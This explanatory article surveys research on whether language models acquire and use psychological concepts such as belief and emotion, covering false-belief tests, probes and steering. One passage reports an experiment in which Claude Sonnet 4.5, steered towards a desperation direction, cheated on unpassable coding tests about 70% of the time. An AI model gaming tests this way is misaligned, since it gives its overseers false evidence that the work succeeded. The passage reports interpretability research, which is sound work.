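# Whether language models learn psychological concepts from pretraining text and use them without task-specific training

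## What it means for a language model to have and use a psychological concept

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. A good deal of that text concerns minds, including psychology textbooks, personality questionnaires, novels, advice columns and arguments on forums. A psychological concept is any concept that people use to describe or explain minds. Examples include fear, belief, traits such as extraversion, and theoretical effects such as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with how one acts.

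Researchers disagree about whether language models learn psychological concepts from text, and whether those concepts affect what a model does on tasks it wasn't trained for. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because people mean different things by "having" a concept.

### Predicting text and predicting people

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce that penalty. It repeats this over a vast body of text, and nobody programs in rules about grammar or about emotions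 such as grief.

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given, whether a recipe or a suicide note. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it until the assistant's replies fit their preferences. Almost everyone who chats with a commercial model is talking to a post-trained one.

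As a language model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to make its prediction. Activations vary with the text. Researchers can read properties from them with a simple classifier (a probe) or alter them to see whether the model's behaviour changes (steering).

Why would any of this teach a model about minds? Consider an invented passage:

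> Ruth kept the rent money in a tin in the kitchen. While she slept, her son moved it to a coat in the hall. At dawn a man began pounding on the door and shouting about the rent. Ruth ran to get the money from the

Most readers would continue with "kitchen" because Ruth falsely believes the money is there, although it is in the hall and "hall" is the more recent word. If the next sentence begins "Her hands", then "shook" is a better guess than "rested", though the passage never mentions fear. If the next word is "kitchen", a model that gave it a probability of 60% receives a penalty of about 0.5, while a model that tracked only the money's location and gave it 5% receives a penalty of about 3. Over millions of stories, training favours internal arrangements that reduce this penalty, and keeping track of what each character believes and feels would be one of them.

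Suppose Ruth leaves money in the kitchen, and her son moves it to the hall while she is out. A language model could answer that she will look in the kitchen by representing her belief, or by following a crude rule that people look where the story first put the thing. The second route is surface pattern matching, which means getting the right answer from wording, familiar templates or memorised items without representing what the concept stands for. If Ruth instead watches her son move the money, the rule still gives "kitchen", but an answer based on her belief would be "hall". Psychologists call a test built on this plan a false-belief task.

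Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that training pushes a model to tell two contexts apart if doing so helps it predict the next token. Because the same thing can be described in countless ways, a single internal feature that covers all the descriptions is useful. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, apply this reasoning to emotions. A frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the frustration can predict the reply better. The reasoning extends from passing states to lasting traits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style, and points out that inferring them makes the speaker's text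 easier to predict.

These arguments are about incentives, and the existence of an incentive doesn't show that a model has responded to it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completed a story in which Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David, not knowing that he is after the same job, and David writes her a lukewarm one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that this completion requires representing what both characters believe and want. That may be true, but office betrayal is also a common plot, and a single fluent completion can't show whether the model represented the characters' beliefs and desires or followed a familiar story.

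### Text that states psychology and text that displays it

A language model could learn something about desperation both from text that makes claims about it and from text that shows examples of it. A textbook may state that desperate people take risks they would otherwise refuse, while a novel may show a man three months behind on his rent selling his father's watch to a stranger, without using the word "desperate". Textbooks, questionnaires, research papers and self-help books mostly make claims about psychology, while fiction, forums and ordinary conversation mostly show examples of it.

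Far more web text displays psychological states than explains them. *Organize the Web* (2025) classified a web corpus by format and found that personal blogs made up 22.9%, nonfiction 6.6%, academic writing 2.7%, creative writing 1.9% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. These categories fit the distinction only loosely, since most academic writing is not about psychology and a blogger may explain anxiety in one paragraph and exhibit it in the next. Still, explicit psychology can only be a small share of web text, and people write about their lives all over the web. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) supports this. It scored documents on focalization, roughly how far a text presents things through someone's point of view. Creative writing, personal blogs and comment sections scored high, as did user reviews, which can show a writer's disappointment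 even when the subject is a dishwasher.

Text that describes psychology can change how a model behaves, as well as what it can recite. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training had included no demonstrations of this. So when a model behaves as textbooks say people behave, it may have learned the pattern from people's own writing or from the textbooks' descriptions.

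### Three grades of possession

Saying that a language model has the concept of desperation might mean three things. The model can state facts about desperation. It can represent desperation internally, in a way that responds to the condition across different wordings. Or it can use the concept, so that the representation changes its conclusions or actions when nobody has asked about desperation.

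Stating a concept's definition is the easiest ability to test, but it is the weakest evidence that a model has the concept. Any recent assistant can define desperation competently, but a dictionary also contains a competent definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The psychological concepts were eleven biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy and catastrophizing. When given forum posts and asked whether the writer showed a bias they had correctly defined, the models were right only about 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

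The models did much better at inventing examples of biases than at classifying them. When asked to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors and the weakest model failed 27% of the time. This contrast makes the classification result harder to interpret. Whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of judgement, and the answer key was a majority vote of three psychologists. Mancoridis and colleagues defended the fairness of their tasks with examples of mistakes people would not make, rather than with a human score.

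Learning a fact well enough to recognise it in new words falls between reciting the fact and representing the concept. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a concept (dog) from conceptual knowledge (a dog has four legs). They gave real concepts invented names so that the models could not already know them, trained models such as GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.1 8B on statements about them, and then tested the models with sentence patterns absent from the training set. Success on this test takes more than memorising a sentence, but it does not show that the model would recognise an unlabelled instance of the concept.

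Sofroniew and colleagues looked for evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has and uses emotion concepts such as desperation. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and told it not to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. For desperation, this gave a direction, which is a pattern in the activations that the desperation stories share. They then gave the model a message from someone who had been out of work for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. The activations just before the model's reply aligned with the desperation direction, even though the message never mentions desperation. For messages about a dead dog or a stolen promotion, the activations aligned with the directions for other emotions.

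Beckmann and Queloz would call the response to the eviction notice sensitivity, and the weaker response to other troubles specificity. For a feature to be comparable to a human concept, they also require that it help produce the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because an internal pattern might track desperation as a by-product of prediction without affecting anything the model does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly includes use among its criteria for beliefs, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. It warns that many internal structures would pass a test of coherence alone.

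The desperation direction affects what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so it had to either admit defeat or cheat. It cheated about 5% of the time when they steered against desperation and about 70% of the time when they steered towards it. In one steered run, it cheated even though nothing in its output sounded desperate. A concept is used "unasked", in the sense meant here, when it affects what the model does although the prompt neither names it nor asks about it. Because steering is an artificial intervention, it shows what the direction can do more clearly than what it ordinarily does. In an unsteered run, the direction became more active as the model's attempts failed, which is consistent with ordinary use but doesn't prove it.

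A model may have one of these abilities and lack another. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying them to behaviour. A model may also use more than one kind of mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz argue that memorised fragments and shallow heuristics exist alongside more abstract features in the same network, so it is useful to ask which of them the model relies on for a given task.

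The three abilities concern information and its effects, and none of them implies that the model feels anything or is conscious. A novelist can track a character's desperation closely enough to decide what the character does next without feeling desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues describe "functional emotions" in Claude and state that these do not imply subjective experience. They also found that the same directions respond to the emotions of the user and of fictional characters, which fits a general representation of emotion better than a mood of the model's own.

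### What "without task-specific training" excludes

"Without task-specific training" means that the model has not been trained on the task under test, for instance on a few thousand false-belief stories with their answers. A zero-shot test also excludes worked examples from the prompt. Neither restriction guarantees that the task is new to the model. Psychologists have been publishing false-belief stories since the 1980s, and the pretraining text may well include them or close copies. Researchers call this contamination, and they need to check for it separately.

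The idea is attractive, Shah and Varma (2025) explain in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, because pretraining seems to yield human-like behaviour without extensive tuning for each task. But they also point out that commercial models go through several rounds of tuning after pretraining, and that their makers disclose little about the methods. If an assistant answers the eviction message with tact, it may have drawn on what pretraining taught it about desperate people, or developers may have rewarded tactful answers to hundreds of similar messages. The reply would look the same either way. Marks and colleagues write that they know of no way in which Claude's post-training directly encourages it to express emotion. This is informative because it comes from Claude's developer, but outsiders cannot check it.

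Testing base models avoids much of this, though less than it once did, because many developers now insert a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes mixtures that include question-and-answer pairs and instructions similar to those used in post-training. It reports that making instructions as little as 1% of the samples noticeably reduces the instruction tuning a model needs afterwards. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) includes an instruction dataset among the mixtures it tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that about 40% of the two models' mid-training budget went to reasoning, 30% to coding and agent work, and 30% to general chat, which included dialogue and instruction-following. A model that has been through such a stage has already been trained to answer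 questions, even if it is released as a base model.

General practice of that kind is not training on a psychological task, and counting it as such would leave almost no models to test. The harder cases are those where post-training affects the trait or ability under study. If developers have shaped an assistant's warmth, that warmth is weak evidence that pretraining alone produces warmth, but the assistant can still reasonably be used to test whether a model can follow a story about a misplaced tin. Later shaping also doesn't show that the model learned the concept late. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits very early in the pretraining of an open model, and they still worked for steering after post-training. It is uncertain how long that continuity will hold. Anthropic has raised the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training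 will make assistants less like the characters that pretraining taught them to simulate.

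## Four views of what models learn about minds

Suppose a language model finishes the story about Ruth's rent money by sending her to the tin in the kitchen, and then fails on a slightly different version. Researchers have four main explanations for these mixed results, and more than one could be true. The model may have learned to model people because doing so helps it predict what they write. It may be matching the story to others it has seen. It may understand what Ruth believes but often fail to use that understanding. Or it may handle Ruth's belief with a general method for out-of-date information that would work equally well on an old photograph.

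### Character modelling

The case for character modelling starts with how text comes about. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes a writer as someone with beliefs B and desires D, who forms an intention I to communicate something and then produces an utterance U. Training text contains only the utterances. The probability of any one of them depends on all the states of mind that could have led to it:

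p(U) = Σ p(U | I) × p(I | B, D) × p(B, D)

The sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. Pretraining trains a model to estimate the left-hand side, the probability of the text. The right-hand side describes one way to do this, which is to use the text so far to estimate what the writer believes and wants, then predict what such a person would write next.

Andreas concludes from a survey of earlier experiments and an argument about prediction that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of people's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write. In one example, a model has to continue the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone has written this sentence, so the model has little to copy. To continue it well, the model needs some idea of what else a person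 who believed this would believe. Andreas also compares the web to an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors contradict one another. Each article has a single author, so a model that works out that author's opinions from the first few sentences will predict the rest better.

Like other arguments from incentives, the equation doesn't show that a network works this way. Andreas also admits that the picture is simplified, since people sometimes write with no intention and software generates some web text. Another limit is that a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but working out how someone would pursue a goal can require an open-ended search.

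*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) extends the argument from writers and characters to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by putting a script before the user's first message. The script introduces a dialogue, describes a helpful assistant and gives a few sample exchanges. The most likely continuation is what a person fitting that description would say, so the model plays the role of the assistant.

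Shanahan and colleagues compare this to improvised theatre, because the model's character is not fixed in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Unlike a person, who picks an object at the start and sticks to it, a chatbot gives answers that fit many objects without picking one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one. The chatbot's character is likewise a range of candidates that narrows during the conversation.

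The role-play account mainly describes behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network explicitly represents the characters it plays, so someone could accept their account and still think that models play these characters by matching surface patterns. They discuss only base models, and say it is unclear how well the description applies after post-training.

Sofroniew and colleagues draw on the role-play account but make a stronger claim. They argue that pretraining gives a model internal mechanisms for modelling characters, including their emotions, and that post-training then teaches it to write one particular character, the assistant. Developers cannot specify how the assistant should act in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Concepts learned from stories about other people should therefore affect what the assistant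 does.

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that even if a model is only simulating a character, whatever shapes that character also shapes the model's work. If the model writes code as a desperate person would, the user still receives that code. The researchers expect models to represent hunger and fatigue too, and chose to study emotions because assistants express them so often.

The most general version is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them. One objection is that assistants make mistakes no person would make, such as insisting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while solving much harder problems. Marks and colleagues respond by comparing the language model to a novelist. A character may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist has the fact wrong,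 but the novelist is still writing a character.

That answer is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to refute, because almost any inhuman error can count as clumsy writing. Marks and colleagues do say that output serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against their view. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains.

### Surface statistics

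Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel "theory of mind". In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. He argued that either the tasks don't measure theory of mind and psychologists should reconsider using them on people, or they do and the model has it, which was the conclusion he accepted.

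In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) rejects the dilemma. GPT-3.5 failed when Ullman made small changes to the stories, such as putting the mislabelled food in a transparent bag. To explain why a few failures should outweigh many successes, Ullman imagines a machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the sensible conclusion is that it memorised a table and never learned to multiply.

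The analogy works only if models fail the altered stories because they lack the ability being tested. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) suggests that models often miss a common-sense inference instead, that a character who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could then still reason correctly about the character's beliefs once it knew what the character had noticed. Whether missing this inference counts as a failure of theory of mind depends on how the term is defined, since understanding that seeing leads to knowing is arguably part of it.

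Ullman also argues that the two hypotheses do not deserve equal treatment at the start. People see faces in clouds and attribute intentions to the wind, so they are likely to over-interpret a machine that talks. A model trained on enough text might also achieve what Ullman calls a "smooth tiling" of the possible examples. Its training text would include stories so close to any new one that it could answer by resemblance. Publishing more test cases would then fill the remaining gaps and raise the model's score without showing what it had learned.

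Ullman thinks that even a model that passed every variation might lack theory of mind. People judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour, so they don't feel rude when they ignore a recorded "have a nice day". Children also hear far less language than a model is trained on, so the same test score can support different conclusions about a child and a model. Ullman still believes that silicon could in principle reproduce any human mental ability, including theory of mind.

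Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, give more detail on how surface patterns could produce both the successes and the failures. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from his owner. Language models may pick up equally unhelpful cues. Few stories describe someone looking into a clear bag of popcorn and correctly concluding that it contains popcorn, because writers tend to leave out the obvious and a person misled by a label makes a better story. A model trained on such text may therefore expect the character to be misled even when the bag is transparent. Post-training for helpfulness could add to the problem if it leads a model to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that the character cannot read.

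Another worry is contamination, meaning that models may have seen the test material during training. Shapira and colleagues argue that nobody can test whether theory of mind "emerged" from ordinary training without seeing the training data. They note that OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a public collection of benchmarks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still lists memorised wording as a possible explanation for GPT-4's success.

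The same reasoning applies when a model itself seems to show a psychological effect. GPT-4o's attitude to Vladimir Putin shifts after it writes an essay for or against him, much as people's attitudes shift under cognitive dissonance. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues dispute the interpretation of this finding, arguing that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can sway a model's answers dramatically. An essay about Putin is a large piece of text about him that the model has just written before evaluating him, so explaining the shift doesn't require anything like a sense of self.

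Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and had explicitly denied it showed sentience. They also stress that the shift was larger when GPT-4o had ostensibly chosen which essay to write. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether apparent choice has an effect beyond that of the essay's content.

Some critics go further than Ullman or Shapira and colleagues and dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that such critics rarely specify which capacity is missing or show that models lack it. This objection is fair against those critics but weaker against Ullman, who names the capacity (applying a principle after trivial changes to the task) and tests for it.

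### Unapplied competence

Psychologists have long distinguished working out what someone believes from using that knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, by Saxena and colleagues, draws on Ian Apperly's division of theory of mind into inferring a mental state, storing it and using it. The paper notes that people with certain clinical profiles can correctly say what another person believes and still fail to use this to predict what that person will do, so models might also infer beliefs correctly without using them.

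Suppose Ruth believes the money is in the kitchen and tells the man at the door so, but it is in the hall. A model might correctly identify her belief and still call her a liar because what she said is false. Saxena and colleagues offer two hypotheses about this kind of error. The first, a capacity limitation, is that the model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction or judgement, in which case a more capable model is needed. The second, latent competence, is that the model has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently in ordinary use, in which case researchers need better ways of drawing out what it can already do.

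The argument for latent competence is that the model already had the relevant knowledge, but the original prompt did not elicit it. The model answers the direct question about Ruth's belief correctly. It also withdraws the accusation when reminded to consider what Ruth knows, even though the reminder adds no new facts about the tin or the hall.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that improvement under assistance shows that ordinary testing understates what a model can achieve, but not that the model already had all the required knowledge. The assistance may have supplied some of it. Shapira and colleagues had raised a similar worry that prompting aids may reveal the structure of the task, much as the owner's hints did for Clever Hans. If a prompt reminds the model to consider what Ruth knows, the model no longer has to notice for itself that her ignorance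 matters, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because when a reminder fails, its defenders can always suppose that a better one would have worked. Saxena and colleagues themselves say that persistent errors do not prove an intrinsic deficit. The hypothesis is informative only if someone specifies in advance which kinds of help should work and which should not.

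### General machinery

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) argues that language models solve false-belief tasks in the same way they could handle any outdated record, such as an old photograph. Suppose Ruth's son moves money out of a tin in her kitchen without her knowing. Ruth still thinks the money is in the tin, and a photograph taken before he moved it still shows it there. To say where Ruth thinks the money is, or what the photograph shows, one has to notice that the record is out of date and retrieve the old location instead of the new one.

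The comparison comes from psychology, where Deborah Zaitchik used "false" photographs to study young children in 1990. Brain-imaging studies have since found that the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The standard interpretation is that people have dedicated mechanisms for thinking about minds.

A language model has no obvious need for such machinery. Its training text is full of outdated records, including old maps, photographs, and computer code in which a copied list stays the same after the original changes. A mechanism that handles all of these would reduce the training penalty far more often than one that works only on stories about people like Ruth.

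Sahin and colleagues compare this account with two others. If a model has memorised false-belief stories, the parts that produce its answers should depend on the conventions of those stories. If it has a mechanism specific to beliefs, some parts should affect its answers about beliefs but not about photographs. If it has a general mechanism, the same parts should produce its answers about beliefs, photographs and code, and a signal taken from one kind of task should change the answer in another. They favour the general mechanism after examining two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it.

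Their claim is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. They acknowledge that they may have missed belief-specific circuits, or that the models may rely on very abstract templates. They also leave open whether the mechanism arises in pretraining or later. The argument also does not extend readily to other mental states such as fear, because Ruth's fear of the man at the door is not an out-of-date record of anything.

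A model that uses general machinery to track beliefs may still have a concept of belief. An accountant adds up debts with the same arithmetic she would use for apples, but she understands that people must repay debts and may worry about them. Similarly, a model might find Ruth's outdated belief with a general mechanism and then connect it to other things it knows about believing, for instance that Ruth, unlike the photograph, will be surprised by what is in the tin.

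### Where the views agree and conflict

The character-modelling and general-machinery views are compatible, because a model could track what its characters believe with the same parts it uses for photographs. The two views conflict only if one also claims that models have separate machinery for minds, and Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly decline to give emotion concepts any special status.

There is more tension between character modelling and unapplied competence. Stories often describe what a character does without stating what the character believes. A model that learned about minds by predicting stories should therefore be at least as good at predicting Ruth's next move as at naming her belief. Unapplied competence implies that the model would name her belief correctly but predict her move poorly. Perhaps a test question draws on the model's knowledge differently because it resembles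 an exam more than a story. Marks and colleagues could also attribute the poor predictions to the model's limited ability to portray a character. Each explanation would need its own evidence.

Defenders of the surface-statistics and latent-competence views often draw opposite conclusions from the same failure. When a model fails the transparent-bag task, Ullman infers that it never learned the general principle, while a defender of latent competence infers that it learned the principle but didn't use it. If a reminder corrects the model's answer, that supports latent competence only if the reminder would not have helped a pattern matcher just as much.

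The surface-statistics and general-machinery views are easy to confuse because both attribute less to models than the view that models reason about minds as people do. The two views predict different results on new material. Memorising stories about misplaced objects would not help a model with photographs or code, whereas a general mechanism would. But this difference shrinks as the patterns become more abstract, because a template that works for beliefs, photographs and code, whatever the wording, is hard to distinguish from a general mechanism.

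The deepest conflict is between surface statistics and the stronger form of character modelling, which disagree about whether anything inside the model stands for Ruth's belief or fear and affects what the model does. Ullman argues that the process matters as well as the output. By that argument, evidence about what happens inside a model matters more here than another high score on a set of stories, which could not settle the question.

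None of these researchers addresses all six questions in the table, so some entries are inferences from a view's premises. "No prediction" means the view is compatible with either answer.

| Question | Character modelling | Surface statistics | Unapplied competence | General machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there more than recall? | Yes. Models infer the states of new characters. | Little. Success should drop when the wording changes and the principle stays the same. | Yes, and more than ordinary testing reveals. | Yes. The mechanism should work on new content. |
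| Do representations cause behaviour? | Yes, including the assistant's own behaviour. | Wording and context drive answers. Any internal trace of a mental state may be a by-product. | Sometimes, but unreliably without help. | Yes. A signal that a record is out of date should change the answer. |
| Is the mechanism specific to minds? | Not necessarily. It serves characters but may share parts with other tasks. | No. It depends on familiar wording and templates. | No prediction. | No, at least for simple false-belief tasks. |
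| Does it come from pretraining? | Yes. Post-training selects and refines what is already there. | The patterns come from training data, but outsiders cannot tell which stage without seeing the data. | No prediction. | No prediction. |
| Is it used unprompted? | Yes, because predicting what people do requires it. | Only where the situation resembles familiar text. | Often not. Reminders should help. | Yes, where a task involves an out-of-date record. |
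| Does the model itself behave as psychology describes? | Often, because the assistant is a human-like character, though limited ability may distort it. | It may appear to, but irrelevant changes to the prompt should alter the effect. | No prediction. A model may know about an effect without showing it. | No prediction. |

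## What probing, ablation and behavioural tests can prove

A correct answer about Ruth's rent money doesn't show whether a language model represented her false belief or matched a familiar story. To find out, researchers can vary the question and compare the answers, search the model's activations for the belief, or change the activations and see how the answer changes. Each method can support a stronger conclusion than the one before it, but all three can mislead people who accept the results uncritically.

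### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test scores what a model writes in response to a prompt. Outsiders can run one on any model, including commercial ones whose activations they cannot inspect. The difficulty is finding prompts that a model with the concept would answer differently from a model that only matches patterns.

One solution is the minimal pair, two prompts that differ in the concept and almost nothing else. In the stories about Ruth, for example, she either sleeps or watches while her son moves the money. A model that always names the first hiding place gets exactly one of the two stories right, so researchers should score the two answers as a pair.

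Sofroniew and colleagues used minimal pairs to test the emotion directions they had found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one pair, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, and the dose taken is either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. In the model's later layers, the direction for "terrified" was more active for the dangerous dose. The prompts differ by only one digit, so emotional vocabulary can't explain the difference.

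A model can also respond to a change in the prompt without responding as people do. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested several models on the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk while a loss is still on paper, because they might win the money back, and less once the loss is realized, meaning they have paid it. They described gains and losses of various sizes and asked the models for their next wager, up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The wagers varied systematically with the description, but larger realized losses led to larger wagers, the opposite of the human pattern. The models would have passed a test that checked only whether the description affected the wager, so a good test specifies the direction of the effect in advance.

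In a rewording test, the researcher changes the names, setting and phrasing but keeps the situation, so a model with the concept should give the same answer. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sclar and colleagues, who generated false-belief stories and searched for ones that models would get wrong. GPT-4o answered 9% of these correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none correctly. But adults also fail some altered false-belief stories, so a model's low score is hard to interpret without human scores on the same items.

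Some tasks require only a knowledge of which words go together. Suppose a model predicts that someone who loves parties will also enjoy talking to strangers. It may know something about extraversion, or the two phrases may simply occur in similar texts. Researchers can check this with a semantic-similarity baseline. They convert each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for phrases with similar meanings, and measure the closeness of two embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

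similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Researchers can also try to predict a test's answers from word similarity alone. If these predictions are as accurate as the model's answers, the test gives no reason to credit the model with more than word associations. Sofroniew and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own finding that a model's emotion directions are arranged by pleasantness and intensity, much like people's ratings of emotions. They expected that a simple embedding of the emotion words might show the same arrangement. Doing no better than word similarity doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept, however, because people's concepts help determine which words they use together.

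Researchers need to check separately for contamination, which occurs when test items appear in the training data. If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test items and close copies. Otherwise, they can give the model the first half of a published item and see whether it recites the rest, or write new items after the model's training data were collected. None of these checks is conclusive. A model may have learned from an item it cannot recite, and a newly written story may follow an old template.

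Comparing models with people requires a further assumption about how a model's outputs correspond to what psychologists measure, which Shah and Varma call a linking hypothesis. For example, researchers often treat a word's improbability under a model as a stand-in for the time people take to read it. The more these two kinds of measurement differ, the less a match between them explains.

Consistent success on minimal pairs, rewordings and new items shows that a model's answers follow the concept across the situations tested. Researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to find out how it arrives at those answers.

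### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, researchers collect activations for texts with known labels, such as "afraid" and "calm", and usually fit a linear classifier:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the list of activations for a token, and A and b contain numbers that training adjusts. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. If the probe labels new texts correctly more often than chance, researchers call the property linearly decodable.

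A probe can score well partly because of what it learns during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They then built a control task by giving every word a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might count as a past-tense verb wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

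A linear probe of ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of computation scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more powerful probe could have reached 97.3% largely by memorising, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a fixed random tag, whereas in natural language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity can rank probes misleadingly.

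It helps to design the control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an internal state will lead a model to the right answer. Such a probe might learn only that states at some positions in the text lead to the right answer more often. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link to the particular state. The real probes still beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For an emotion probe, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among stories on the same topic, in case the probe has learned to detect a topic, such as forests, that often appears alongside fear.

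### An emotion probe that passed its test and still failed

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions respond to whatever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words. For example, if a furious character chats calmly about the weather, the direction for anger doesn't stay active throughout. They also trained a probe to test whether the model keeps a constant record of how each speaker feels.

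Researchers generated dialogues in which a preamble described a character's emotional state, and varied how that state related to what the character then said. They pooled the dialogues and trained a linear classifier on activations from the character's turns to pick the right emotion out of 15, keeping a tenth of the data for testing. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
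|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

These figures alone are not enough to establish a lasting record of emotion. The probe was right almost six times as often as chance even when the character talked about a neutral topic, but Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that it may have picked up quirks of the generated dialogues. When they ran it over a large collection of natural documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and the activations were very weak throughout.

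The test data couldn't expose this because they came from the same set of dialogues. If the model that wrote the dialogues tended to use certain phrases or plots when portraying hidden jealousy, those patterns would appear in both the training and the test data. A control task with random labels might not have exposed the problem either, because it measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, whereas these patterns correlate with the correct labels. Testing on a different kind of text revealed the failure. The directions that Sofroniew and colleagues had derived from short stories did much better on the same kind of check, responding most strongly to passages that illustrated the right emotion.

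The failure doesn't rule out that the model keeps a lasting record of a speaker's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model could represent the emotion in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or retrieve the information from earlier text when needed. They treat the high accuracy as insufficient evidence of a lasting record and leave open whether one exists.

### Directions from differences of means

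A simpler way to find a concept is to compare average activations. Researchers collect texts with the concept and texts without it, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

v = μ(with) − μ(without)

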